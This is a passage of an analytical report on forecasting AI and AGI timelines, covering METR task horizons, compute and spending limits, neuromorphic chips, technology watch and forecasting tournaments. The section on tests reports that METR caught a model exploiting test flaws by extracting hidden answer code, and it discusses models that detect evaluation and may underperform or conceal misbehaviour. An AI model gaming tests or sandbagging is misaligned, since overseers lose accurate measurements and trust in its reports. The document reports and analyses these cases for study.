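METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can usually score the answers. An intelligence officer works with missing reports, an enemy who is trying to deceive, and colleagues who know things that nobody wrote down. METR acknowledges this difference, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. They also scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans reflect a capable newcomer, who would take longer than someone who already knew the system.

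Evidence from real work suggests that the gap is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. He found that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI's models and 41 times too long for Google's. When he used the best model from any company as of 1 September, the ratios rose to 133 and 177, which put the horizon on real work at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

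Messy work may follow the same trend with a delay. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from very different levels. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months if the time horizon doubles every four months and 35 months if it doubles every seven. If so, a planner could keep the trend and add two or three years for staff work.

Naam doesn't accept this, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If the gap keeps widening, no fixed delay will correct for it. His evidence for a gap is strong, but his evidence that it is widening covers only a few months at one company. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses. The Pentagon could settle much of this for its own purposes by timing officers on a sample of real planning jobs and giving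 the same jobs to AI agents every six months.

### Models outgrow the tests, and some cheat

A test stops measuring progress once models solve nearly all of it. In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks that would take a person more than eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR (2026) reported the next month that the enlarged set was already nearly saturated. Only five of the 31 long tasks had times based on people successfully completing them, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

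One solution is to write longer tasks, as METR did for its November update, but this quickly becomes expensive. To time three people on each of a hundred 200-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 30 years of skilled work, and models might have improved further by the time they finished. Developers can also compare models on many benchmarks, as Epoch does with its index, so that no single test has to cover the whole range of capability.

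Cheating is harder to deal with. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any other public model evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The task horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. The difference between 11 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, so the choice of how to score cheating could move a forecast by 18 months even on the faster trend.

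METR concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other frontier models. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but if evaluators use the old trend to decide which measurement to believe, forecasters can't then count that measurement as new evidence that the trend has continued.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then do worse on purpose, which would make progress look slower, or behave unusually well, which would make it look safer. METR, which had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw written reasoning, saw the model reason about its test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was fairly overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But it added that if later models appeared to misbehave much less, they might have learned to hide it, and that outsiders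 could not rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

Results from actual use can partly protect capability forecasts against models that hide abilities in tests. A model can't fake a working program or a successful break-in, so these results set a minimum for what AI can do. Planners should raise their estimates whenever the results show greater ability than the test scores.

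### Money, power and chips can run short

Spending on AI cannot grow exponentially forever. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending was growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Two more years at that rate would raise its annual spending from about $40 billion to $640 billion. In June, Epoch found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, which would make them more dependent on borrowing or reserves.

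The supply of chips imposes a similar limit. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, while the world's total has grown only 3.3-fold, so the largest training runs' share of the total grows by about half each year. Developers can keep this up for some time because a single run still uses a small part of the world's chips, but eventually they will have to slow down or take capacity away from paying customers.

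A shortage doesn't have to slow AI progress by the same amount, though. After 2023, annual growth in new chip capacity fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold, yet test scores rose faster from 2024. Epoch AI notes that this speed-up roughly coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A forecast based on chip sales alone would have wrongly predicted a slowdown. A financial crash would give defence planners reason to assume a longer doubling time, but it would be weak evidence that progress had ended.

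### AI that speeds up AI research

The trend could also bend upwards if AI systems help build their successors. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for signs of this. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain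 the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

These numbers greatly affect a forecast. If a speed-up on the benchmarks shortens the doubling time of the task horizon in proportion, a horizon that doubles every four months would grow over 24 months by about 340-fold with a speed-up of 1.4 and about 2,700-fold with a speed-up of 1.9, compared with 64-fold without any speed-up. The disagreement over how to analyse one company's benchmarks would therefore change the forecast more than the choice between the four-month and seven-month trends.

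The acceleration may not keep reinforcing itself for long. Research requires judgement as well as code, and models showed weak judgement in METR's November tests. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Experiments also need chips, whose supply is growing much more slowly than researchers' use of AI. Epoch AI found that the value of coding agents' work at OpenAI, measured at list prices, had been doubling roughly every month, but this measures how much researchers use the agents and doesn't show that research is producing discoveries any faster. However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

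METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Sharing the evidence with a government office that can keep it secret would avoid that problem, so the Steering Committee could ask to see all of it before choosing a doubling time, although Section 1535 gives the committee no power to require this.

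## Watching the hardware: neuromorphic chips and other enabling technologies

Forecasting from a trend line means assuming that developers will keep improving AI in roughly the way they have so far. A new kind of chip or learning method could make that assumption wrong, which is one reason to examine neuromorphic computing, world models and cognitive science, all of which Section 1535 covers. Defence ministries usually handle such questions through technology watch, and NATO and New Zealand have both published recent examples.

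### How technology watch works

Analysts begin by scanning research papers, patents, company announcements and their own government's research programmes for technologies to follow. They revise the resulting list every few years. Wilton Park's *Science and technology trends* reports that NATO has dropped data from its list because it now considers the technology mature, and has added novel materials, energy and propulsion, and next-generation communications.

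Experts then estimate how mature each technology is and how much it would matter. Many ministries rate maturity using technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 4, engineers have made the components work together in a laboratory, and at level 6 they have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions. At level 8, the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked in real operations.

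The readiness scale works better for a radar or a missile, which may spend years between levels 6 and 8, than for AI, because a frontier model can go from training to wide use in months. AGI has no readiness level because there is no agreed system for engineers to test.

In April 2025, NATO released *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, a report by its Science & Technology Organization. The organization's analysts drew on its research programmes, short "Technology Watch Cards", national strategies, think-tank reports, two workshops and several expert surveys. They rated six broad trends from 0 to 10 for their impact on NATO and estimated when each would reach full maturity.

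One of the six trends, the "race for AI and quantum superiority", has a single rating for both technologies, although the analysts describe AI as substantially more mature than quantum technology. It is also unclear how anyone could check in 2045 whether a race had reached full maturity.

The analysts expect AI to help commanders with planning, intelligence and network defence. They mention AGI in only one sentence, noting that it would revolutionise research even more than generative AI if somebody develops it. They give no date or probability for AGI, though they cite experts who expect reliable quantum computing by 2029. Their review of current AI and quantum technology leaves out neuromorphic chips.

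*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* criticises the NATO report for an opaque method and for neglecting disruptive paradigms. Both complaints seem fair. The report's methodology section does not give the survey questions or the number of respondents. The previous edition, *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* by Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, had a public second volume of analysis, while the second volume of the 2025 edition contains classified recommendations. But NATO has produced several of these outlooks, going back at least to Reding and Eaton's *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, so it could compare its older estimates with what has happened since.

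The New Zealand Ministry of Defence (2026) took a more systematic approach in its Long-term Insights Briefing, which considers military capabilities beyond 2035. Its researchers started from the European Defence Agency's list of emerging technologies, then used journals, patents, government and industry reports, and interviews to judge each one's relevance, readiness level and likely impact. The ministry acknowledges that readiness ratings are subjective and that its researchers had limited access to classified work. It did not publish the ratings, so outsiders can't check their accuracy later.

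The ministry expects machines to take over most data analysis and people to guide military systems instead of controlling them directly. It is especially interested in "AI at the edge", or running AI where a sensor collects the data instead of in a distant data centre. It warns that this will need large and reliable supplies of energy. It discusses new computing hardware in the form of photonic chips, which use light instead of electrons, and quantum computers, whose timelines it considers uncertain. It doesn't mention AGI or neuromorphic computing, though neuromorphic chips are one of the more direct ways to address the energy problem it raises.

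A planner could learn a lot from these two documents about what AI might do for a headquarters or a maritime patrol, but almost nothing about whether AGI is coming. The Steering Committee would have to examine each technology in more detail to learn that.

### How a neuromorphic chip works

An ordinary neural network multiplies long lists of numbers, and every artificial neuron produces an output at every step. A spiking neuron mostly stays silent. As Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, explain, it keeps a running total called the membrane potential, which rises when signals arrive and gradually decays when they don't. If the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike. A simple version is:

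V(t) = λV(t−1) + Σ wᵢsᵢ(t)

Here V is the neuron's membrane potential, λ is the share of it that remains from one time step to the next, sᵢ is 1 if input i has just spiked and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the strength of that input's connection to the neuron. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron spikes and V returns to zero.

Suppose λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and a single input has a strength of 0.4. If that input spikes at three steps in a row, V goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, so the neuron fires. If the spikes come ten steps apart, most of each one has leaked away before the next arrives, and V never gets much above 0.6. The neuron therefore responds to a burst but not to scattered spikes, using only a few additions and multiplications.

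Neuromorphic chips save energy in two ways. They are event-driven, so a neuron does work only when a spike reaches it. They also keep memory next to processing, because fetching a number from a separate memory chip can take more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it.

Event-driven systems save the most processing when little in the scene is changing. A camera watching a fence might have a million pixels and record 30 frames a second, so a conventional processor would have to examine 30 million values a second. If only one pixel in a thousand changes between frames, an event-driven system has to process only 30,000 changes a second. It would save much less on a windy day, when moving branches change many more pixels.

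Training a large model is almost the opposite kind of work. Developers feed in huge batches of text that keep most of the hardware busy, leaving few idle neurons to save energy on. They improve the model by calculating how a small change in each connection would affect the model's errors. A spike is all or nothing, so a small change usually has no effect, and developers can't tell from the calculation how to adjust the connection. Researchers can substitute a smooth approximation, but each neuron's state still depends on its previous state. That makes it harder to run thousands of calculations at once, which is how graphics processing units (GPUs), the standard AI chips, get their speed. For similar reasons, Pan and colleagues consider conventional spiking neurons poorly suited to large-scale training.

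### The largest machines

In April 2024, Intel announced Hala Point, a neuromorphic computer it built for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Its 1,152 Loihi 2 chips simulate 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections. The machine is about the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts. In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, whose 960 chips simulate more than two billion neurons and over 100 billion connections on about 2,000 watts.

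Neuron counts are a poor guide to ability. Darwin Monkey has roughly a fortieth as many neurons as the human brain, which has about 86 billion, but its simulated neurons are far simpler than living ones, and a network's abilities depend mostly on how its connections were trained. A better comparison would run the same task on a neuromorphic machine and a GPU and measure speed, accuracy and energy use.

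IBM compared NorthPole, a chip it introduced in October 2023, with a GPU made with a similar manufacturing process. NorthPole doesn't use spikes, but it does put all its memory beside its computing circuits. On a standard image-recognition test, it processed about 25 times as many images per unit of energy as the GPU. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with three billion parameters (the numbers set during training) across 16 NorthPole cards, which produced each word fragment in under a millisecond.

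That design also limits the size of the models NorthPole can run. One chip holds 224 megabytes, so a model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would need more than 2,000 chips just to hold its parameters. NorthPole therefore suits small models that have to respond quickly, such as one that recognises vehicles from a moving aircraft, but not frontier models.

### Spiking language models

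Chinese researchers have tried to get around the training problem by starting with ordinary language models that other developers had already trained. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes two models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, that match many open conventional models after further training on less than 2 per cent of the usual amount of data. That figure overstates the saving, because it leaves out the data used to train the original models.

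The original SpikingBrain models may matter more as evidence about chip supply. The researchers trained them on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX and used no Nvidia chips. But MetaX's GPUs are not neuromorphic, so the project doesn't show that neuromorphic hardware can train a large model.

Pan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, released a successor in April 2026. They converted Alibaba's four-billion-parameter Qwen3 into a five-billion-parameter model that can run with spikes. Converting the text model and a version that also handles images took fewer than 7,000 GPU hours in total, or about nine days on 32 GPUs. For neuromorphic chips, they round the signals inside the model to whole numbers and expand these into sequences of spikes, so that a chip can replace many multiplications with additions.

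| Test | Qwen3 | SpikingBrain2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight general tests | 69.6 | 66.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| Long documents (RULER) | 62.3 | 50.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024), reasoning versions | 76.7 | 33.3 |

The converted model kept about 95 per cent of the original's average score on the general tests but less than half of its score in competition mathematics. Pan and colleagues attribute the mathematics gap mainly to a lack of equally hard training examples. Further training with a Qwen3 model as teacher raised the mathematics score to 46.7. Using spikes lowered performance by only 0.69 per cent, so most of the loss seems to come from other parts of the conversion.

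The energy savings are smaller than those for quiet sensors. About 64 per cent of the places in the spike sequences were empty, so over a third still required work. In a simulation, a neuromorphic circuit used 46.5 to 48.1 per cent less power than a conventional circuit working with 8-bit numbers. Pan and colleagues did not measure the saving on a finished chip.

The largest speed-up came on ordinary GPUs, where SpikingBrain2.0 began answering ten times as fast as the original when given four million tokens (words or parts of words). Spikes did not contribute to this gain, which came from comparing each token with selected or compressed parts of the earlier text instead of with every earlier token. Any developer can use this design without buying a neuromorphic chip.

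### What armed forces want from it

The clearest military use for low-power chips is in sensors that must work unattended for a long time. A 100-watt-hour battery can run a 10-watt processor for ten hours, or a 0.1-watt processor for about six weeks. The New Zealand Ministry of Defence imagines hidden sensor networks guarding forward bases, where the lower-power processor would let soldiers change batteries every six weeks instead of twice a day. It would also give off less heat for an enemy to detect.

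Neuromorphic chips would do little to extend the flight of a small quadcopter, because it uses most of its power to stay in the air. It might use 200 watts to fly and 10 watts to process video, so cutting the processing to 1 watt would extend its flight by only about 4 per cent. Very small drones, gliders and satellites would benefit more because they have less power to spare. If an enemy jams its radio link, a drone may also need to recognise targets or obstacles on board, but a small conventional chip can often do this too.

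Radar is another promising use because it produces a lot of data, most of which doesn't matter. In 2025 European researchers used spiking neurons to estimate the range and angle of objects from radar signals. Their system transmitted 0.02 per cent as much data as a conventional method. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has also funded work on neuromorphic radar processing. If these systems perform as well outside the laboratory, a ministry would have good reason to buy them whatever it believes about AGI.

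### Is it a route to AGI?

Supporters of the neuromorphic route point out that the brain is the only known example of general intelligence and that it runs on about 20 watts. People also learn continuously and from little data, while most language models stop changing once training ends. If these abilities depend on how living neurons compute, copying that computation might produce them in a machine.

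A GPU can simulate a spiking network, though it may need far more time and energy. A neuromorphic chip can therefore make some kinds of thinking fast or efficient enough to be practical, but it can't carry out any that a conventional computer couldn't. Any special route to AGI would have to come from a better learning method, which researchers could first demonstrate in a small simulation.

The spiking language models don't provide such a method. SpikingBrain2.0 got nearly all its ability from Qwen3, which was trained on conventional hardware, and it scores lower than Qwen3 on most tests. The evidence so far favours the view that neuromorphic computing makes narrow systems cheaper to run.

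Cheaper computing could still bring AGI forward a little by letting developers run more or larger models. But even at the slowest rate Epoch AI found, ordinary progress halves the cost of running a model in less than four months. The power savings in Pan and colleagues' simulation would equal only about four months of that progress, even if electricity made up the whole cost.

A spiking model that learned from scratch and beat a conventional model given the same data and energy would be strong evidence for the neuromorphic route. So would a machine that kept learning new skills for months without losing old ones, if conventional models couldn't match it. A larger neuron count would not be strong evidence. Some analysts argue that China is pursuing neuromorphic computing as an alternative to large language models, but its choice of strategy doesn't show that the strategy will work.

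### World models, cognitive science and new chips

World models seem more likely than neuromorphic chips to supply something language models lack. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has long argued that a system trained mainly on text will not understand physical cause and effect well enough to plan. In 2025 his team at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot data. It could direct robot arms to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories absent from its training data.

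AGI probably needs some ability to predict the results of actions, since planning requires it. It is much less certain that AGI needs a separate world model, because a frontier model may learn enough from text, images and its own experience as an agent. The answer also depends on the definition of AGI, since an AI could do most office work with a weak grasp of physics. A fair test would give a world model and a frontier model the same robot, practice time and unfamiliar repair jobs. A large and repeatable advantage for the world model would support treating it as a separate route to AGI.

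Cognitive science offers ideas about learning from few examples. In 2015 Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum built a program that could learn a new handwritten character from one example about as well as people could. It worked by treating each character as a sequence of pen strokes, but the researchers had to build in knowledge of how people write. Nobody has turned the approach into a general system that rivals frontier models.

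Cognitive science is more likely to contribute to memory. Agents that lose track of long projects need a way to keep what they learn, and AGI may well require this ability. However, developers could add it to frontier models, so it may improve the main route to AGI rather than provide a separate one. Convincing evidence would be an agent that worked in a supply office for six months and became much better at the job, without its developer retraining it and without losing older skills.

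AGI is unlikely to depend on any particular chip design, because developers can usually move a model from one kind of chip to another. New designs matter if they greatly increase the computing power a developer can afford. Photonic chips might do this by moving data faster and with less energy. Quantum computers are a less obvious fit because, as the NATO Science & Technology Organization notes, users have to formulate problems carefully to gain any advantage. For either technology, the result to look for is a full training run that produces a competitive model at a much lower total cost, since a record speed on one calculation would be very weak evidence of progress toward AGI.

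### How earlier forecasts turned out

The Pentagon has tried to develop machine intelligence on a schedule before. In 1983 its research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over a decade. DARPA planned to develop faster chips and parallel computers and use them to improve machine vision, speech and reasoning. It then planned to combine these technologies into a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force fighter pilots, and a battle management aid for the Navy.

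The supporting technologies did better than the systems they were meant to produce. DARPA funding helped create powerful parallel computers and much better speech recognition. A planning program from related research helped the US military organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. But the experimental vehicle followed roads slowly and shadows easily disrupted its navigation, and the pilot's assistant never entered service. In 2005, twelve years after the initiative ended, a car built at Stanford University drove itself 132 miles across the desert in a DARPA competition.

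DARPA was right that self-driving vehicles were possible and would need much faster computers, but it wrongly assumed that useful machine intelligence would follow on schedule once the hardware improved. A planner who treats a successful neuromorphic chip as a sign that AGI is near could make the same mistake.

One failed schedule isn't much evidence about technology forecasts in general. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) studied 81 forecasts about ground warfare that five sources had made in the 1990s, nearly all for 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by a US Army intelligence officer.

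Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with four to ten of them judging each forecast. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system that had reached readiness level 8, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti generally took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

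The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Similarly, an earlier study by Albright found that about 80 per cent of forecasts made in 1967 about computing and communications in 2000 were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright suggested that this was because computing had steady trends which forecasters could extend, which, if true, is encouraging for anyone forecasting AI.

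However, 0.76 does not estimate the chance that a forecast about AGI will come true. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts that were too vague to assess, which would probably have excluded any forecast about AGI that didn't define it. They also removed caveats, so that "might be possible" became "will be available". Some of the forecasts were easy, such as one source's prediction of laser-guided tank munitions, which the Soviet Union had already fielded in the 1980s. The list also includes contradictory forecasts about whether combat aircraft would carry laser weapons, though these affect the average only slightly.

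The study also doesn't count important technologies that the forecasters missed, a limitation that Kott and Perconti consider profound. A forecaster who foresaw ten of the twenty most important technologies and made no false predictions would get a perfect score, even though the ten missed technologies could be the more serious problem for a defence ministry.

The scoring was also generous about timing. A forecast that a technology would arrive in 2020 counted as a success even if it had arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti cite a stricter study, by Fye and colleagues in 2013, which allowed an error of 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. Under this test, a forecast made in 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2036 would pass only if it arrived between 2033 and 2039. Of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead, 14 per cent passed, compared with 38 to 39 per cent of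 those with shorter horizons.

Fye's test is closer to what the Pentagon needs, since a defence ministry that prepares for AGI ten years too late gains little from having known it was possible. The Steering Committee could also make its technology watch easier to judge by listing the technologies it dismissed, so that later readers could count how many turned out to matter.

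## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Kott and Perconti could grade old technology forecasts only by removing the caveats and asking scientists for their opinions. Grading is much easier if forecasters give probabilities for events with clear outcomes. In 2011 the US intelligence agencies began a large experiment to find out which people and methods produce the most accurate probabilities.

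### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance to an event that happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. One who gives it 50 per cent scores 0.25, and one who gives it 90 per cent scores 0.01. Lower scores are better, and researchers average them over many questions.

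Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. If an event has a 30 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. Saying 10 per cent or 50 per cent would raise the expected score to 0.25.

### IARPA's tournaments

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran four yearly forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes how five university teams competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts from large crowds. The teams gave daily probabilities on about 500 questions, most of which had an answer within a year. One question, asked in September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

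IARPA compared each team's forecasts with the simple average of forecasts from a separate group of volunteers, and wanted the teams to beat that average by 20 per cent in the first year and 50 per cent in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat it by about 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. IARPA then stopped funding the other teams, as Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* recounts.

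Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, attribute the project's success to training, teamwork, elite teams and better ways of combining forecasts. The training took about an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before and to watch for common errors of judgement. Trained forecasters were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than untrained ones over the four years.

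Teamwork helped more. According to *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, people who shared information and argued in teams during the first year were 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone. The project then grouped the top 2 per cent of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams. They became about 50 per cent more accurate in the second year, although their scores could easily have fallen, since some had probably been lucky in the first.

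The project also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then pushed the average away from 50 per cent. AcaWiki's *The Good Judgment Project*, a summary of the research, lists that last step as the most beneficial. One way to do it is:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

If a is 2, an average forecast of 70 per cent becomes 84 per cent. This adjustment makes sense if each forecaster is cautious because they have only some of the evidence. Ten people who each say 70 per cent for a different reason would be more confident if they knew all ten reasons.

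A ministry may not need an algorithm to combine forecasts if it can find skilled forecasters. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters smashed all accuracy records in their first-ever competition* reports that the forecasts of five elite 12-person teams were almost identical in accuracy to those of the best algorithm, which also used forecasts from 1,200 other people. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but IARPA released the tournament data, so outsiders can check such claims.

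### From politics to technology

IARPA also tried science and technology questions through SciCast, a prediction market run by George Mason University that it funded from late 2013 to 2015. More than 10,000 people signed up. Users could link questions, so that if traders raised the estimated chance of a cheaper battery, for example, the software would also raise that of a longer-range electric truck. Linked questions are useful for forecasting AI, where chips, algorithms and money affect each other. But SciCast closed within two years, so it could test only short forecasts.

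In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology launched Foretell, a public platform for forecasts about technology and security. Its staff broke large questions into smaller ones that a crowd could answer within months or a few years. A planner could use the same method for AGI by asking how many advanced chips China will import next year, or whether an agent will pass a particular hacking test by December. The platform moved to the University of Maryland in 2022 under the name INFER, and RAND later took it over.

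The British government set up an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Within a year, about 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. They used only public information, so officials without access to secret reporting could take part. An internal platform also lets a ministry ask questions that it could not publish without revealing its plans.

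### Forecasters underestimated AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on long-term risks. They debated in teams and tried to persuade each other. Their last forecasts date from 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The two groups' Brier scores on that question were 0.95 and 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50 per cent forecast would have scored. AI also did better than forecasters expected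 on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Across these four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent.

These forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. A planner could therefore start with the trend and ask forecasters for reasons to depart from it.

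The institute started a three-year survey in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and think-tank staff, along with 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public. Progress has already outpaced the panel's forecasts in several areas. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a panel member, compared some of the forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026. The table combines his results with the institute's.

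| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above each group's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
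| Longest task horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by early May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI help by the end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most expected none | None so far |

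The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. LEAP's experts had come closer a year before that result. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter gave 30 per cent.

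The forecasts were much more accurate about the wider economy than about what AI could do. This suggests that a rival may have access to an AI capability years before its armed forces use it widely. But faster progress from 2024 affected nearly every row in the table, so the rows are not independent tests of the forecasters. Anyone who failed to predict the speed-up would have got several answers wrong at once. Todd says he made this mistake, often choosing a figure halfway between the older trend and the faster one.

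People forecasting only a year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were basically right on two benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and fairly close on two more. Forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill and the one of the five benchmarks that a military cyber command would care about most. Some forecasters had neglected to extend the existing trend.

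### Current dates for AGI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, one of the largest of its kind. Respondents gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50 per cent date had been 2060.

In the same survey, the 50 per cent date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116. The two definitions, given in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), are very similar. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person can presumably do every job too. Yet the answers were 69 years apart, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view and reacted to the wording. The dates also depend on how analysts turn a few probabilities from each person into one curve, as *How should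 we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains.

LEAP's more precise definition requires the AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median expert put the date at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047.

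The experts put the chance of AGI arriving this century at 80 per cent and, if it does, the chance of it arriving by 2050 at 50 per cent. Together, these estimates give a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so a reader who remembers only "2050" will overstate how soon the experts expect it. The same calculation gives about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, which is still high enough to affect an order for a warship.

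Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast public questions, has produced much earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in December 2024 Metaculus users gave AGI a 25 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2031. Their definition requires one system to pass a long conversation test, answer exam questions, write programs and direct a robot to assemble a model car, but a system that met it could still be unable to run a supply depot.

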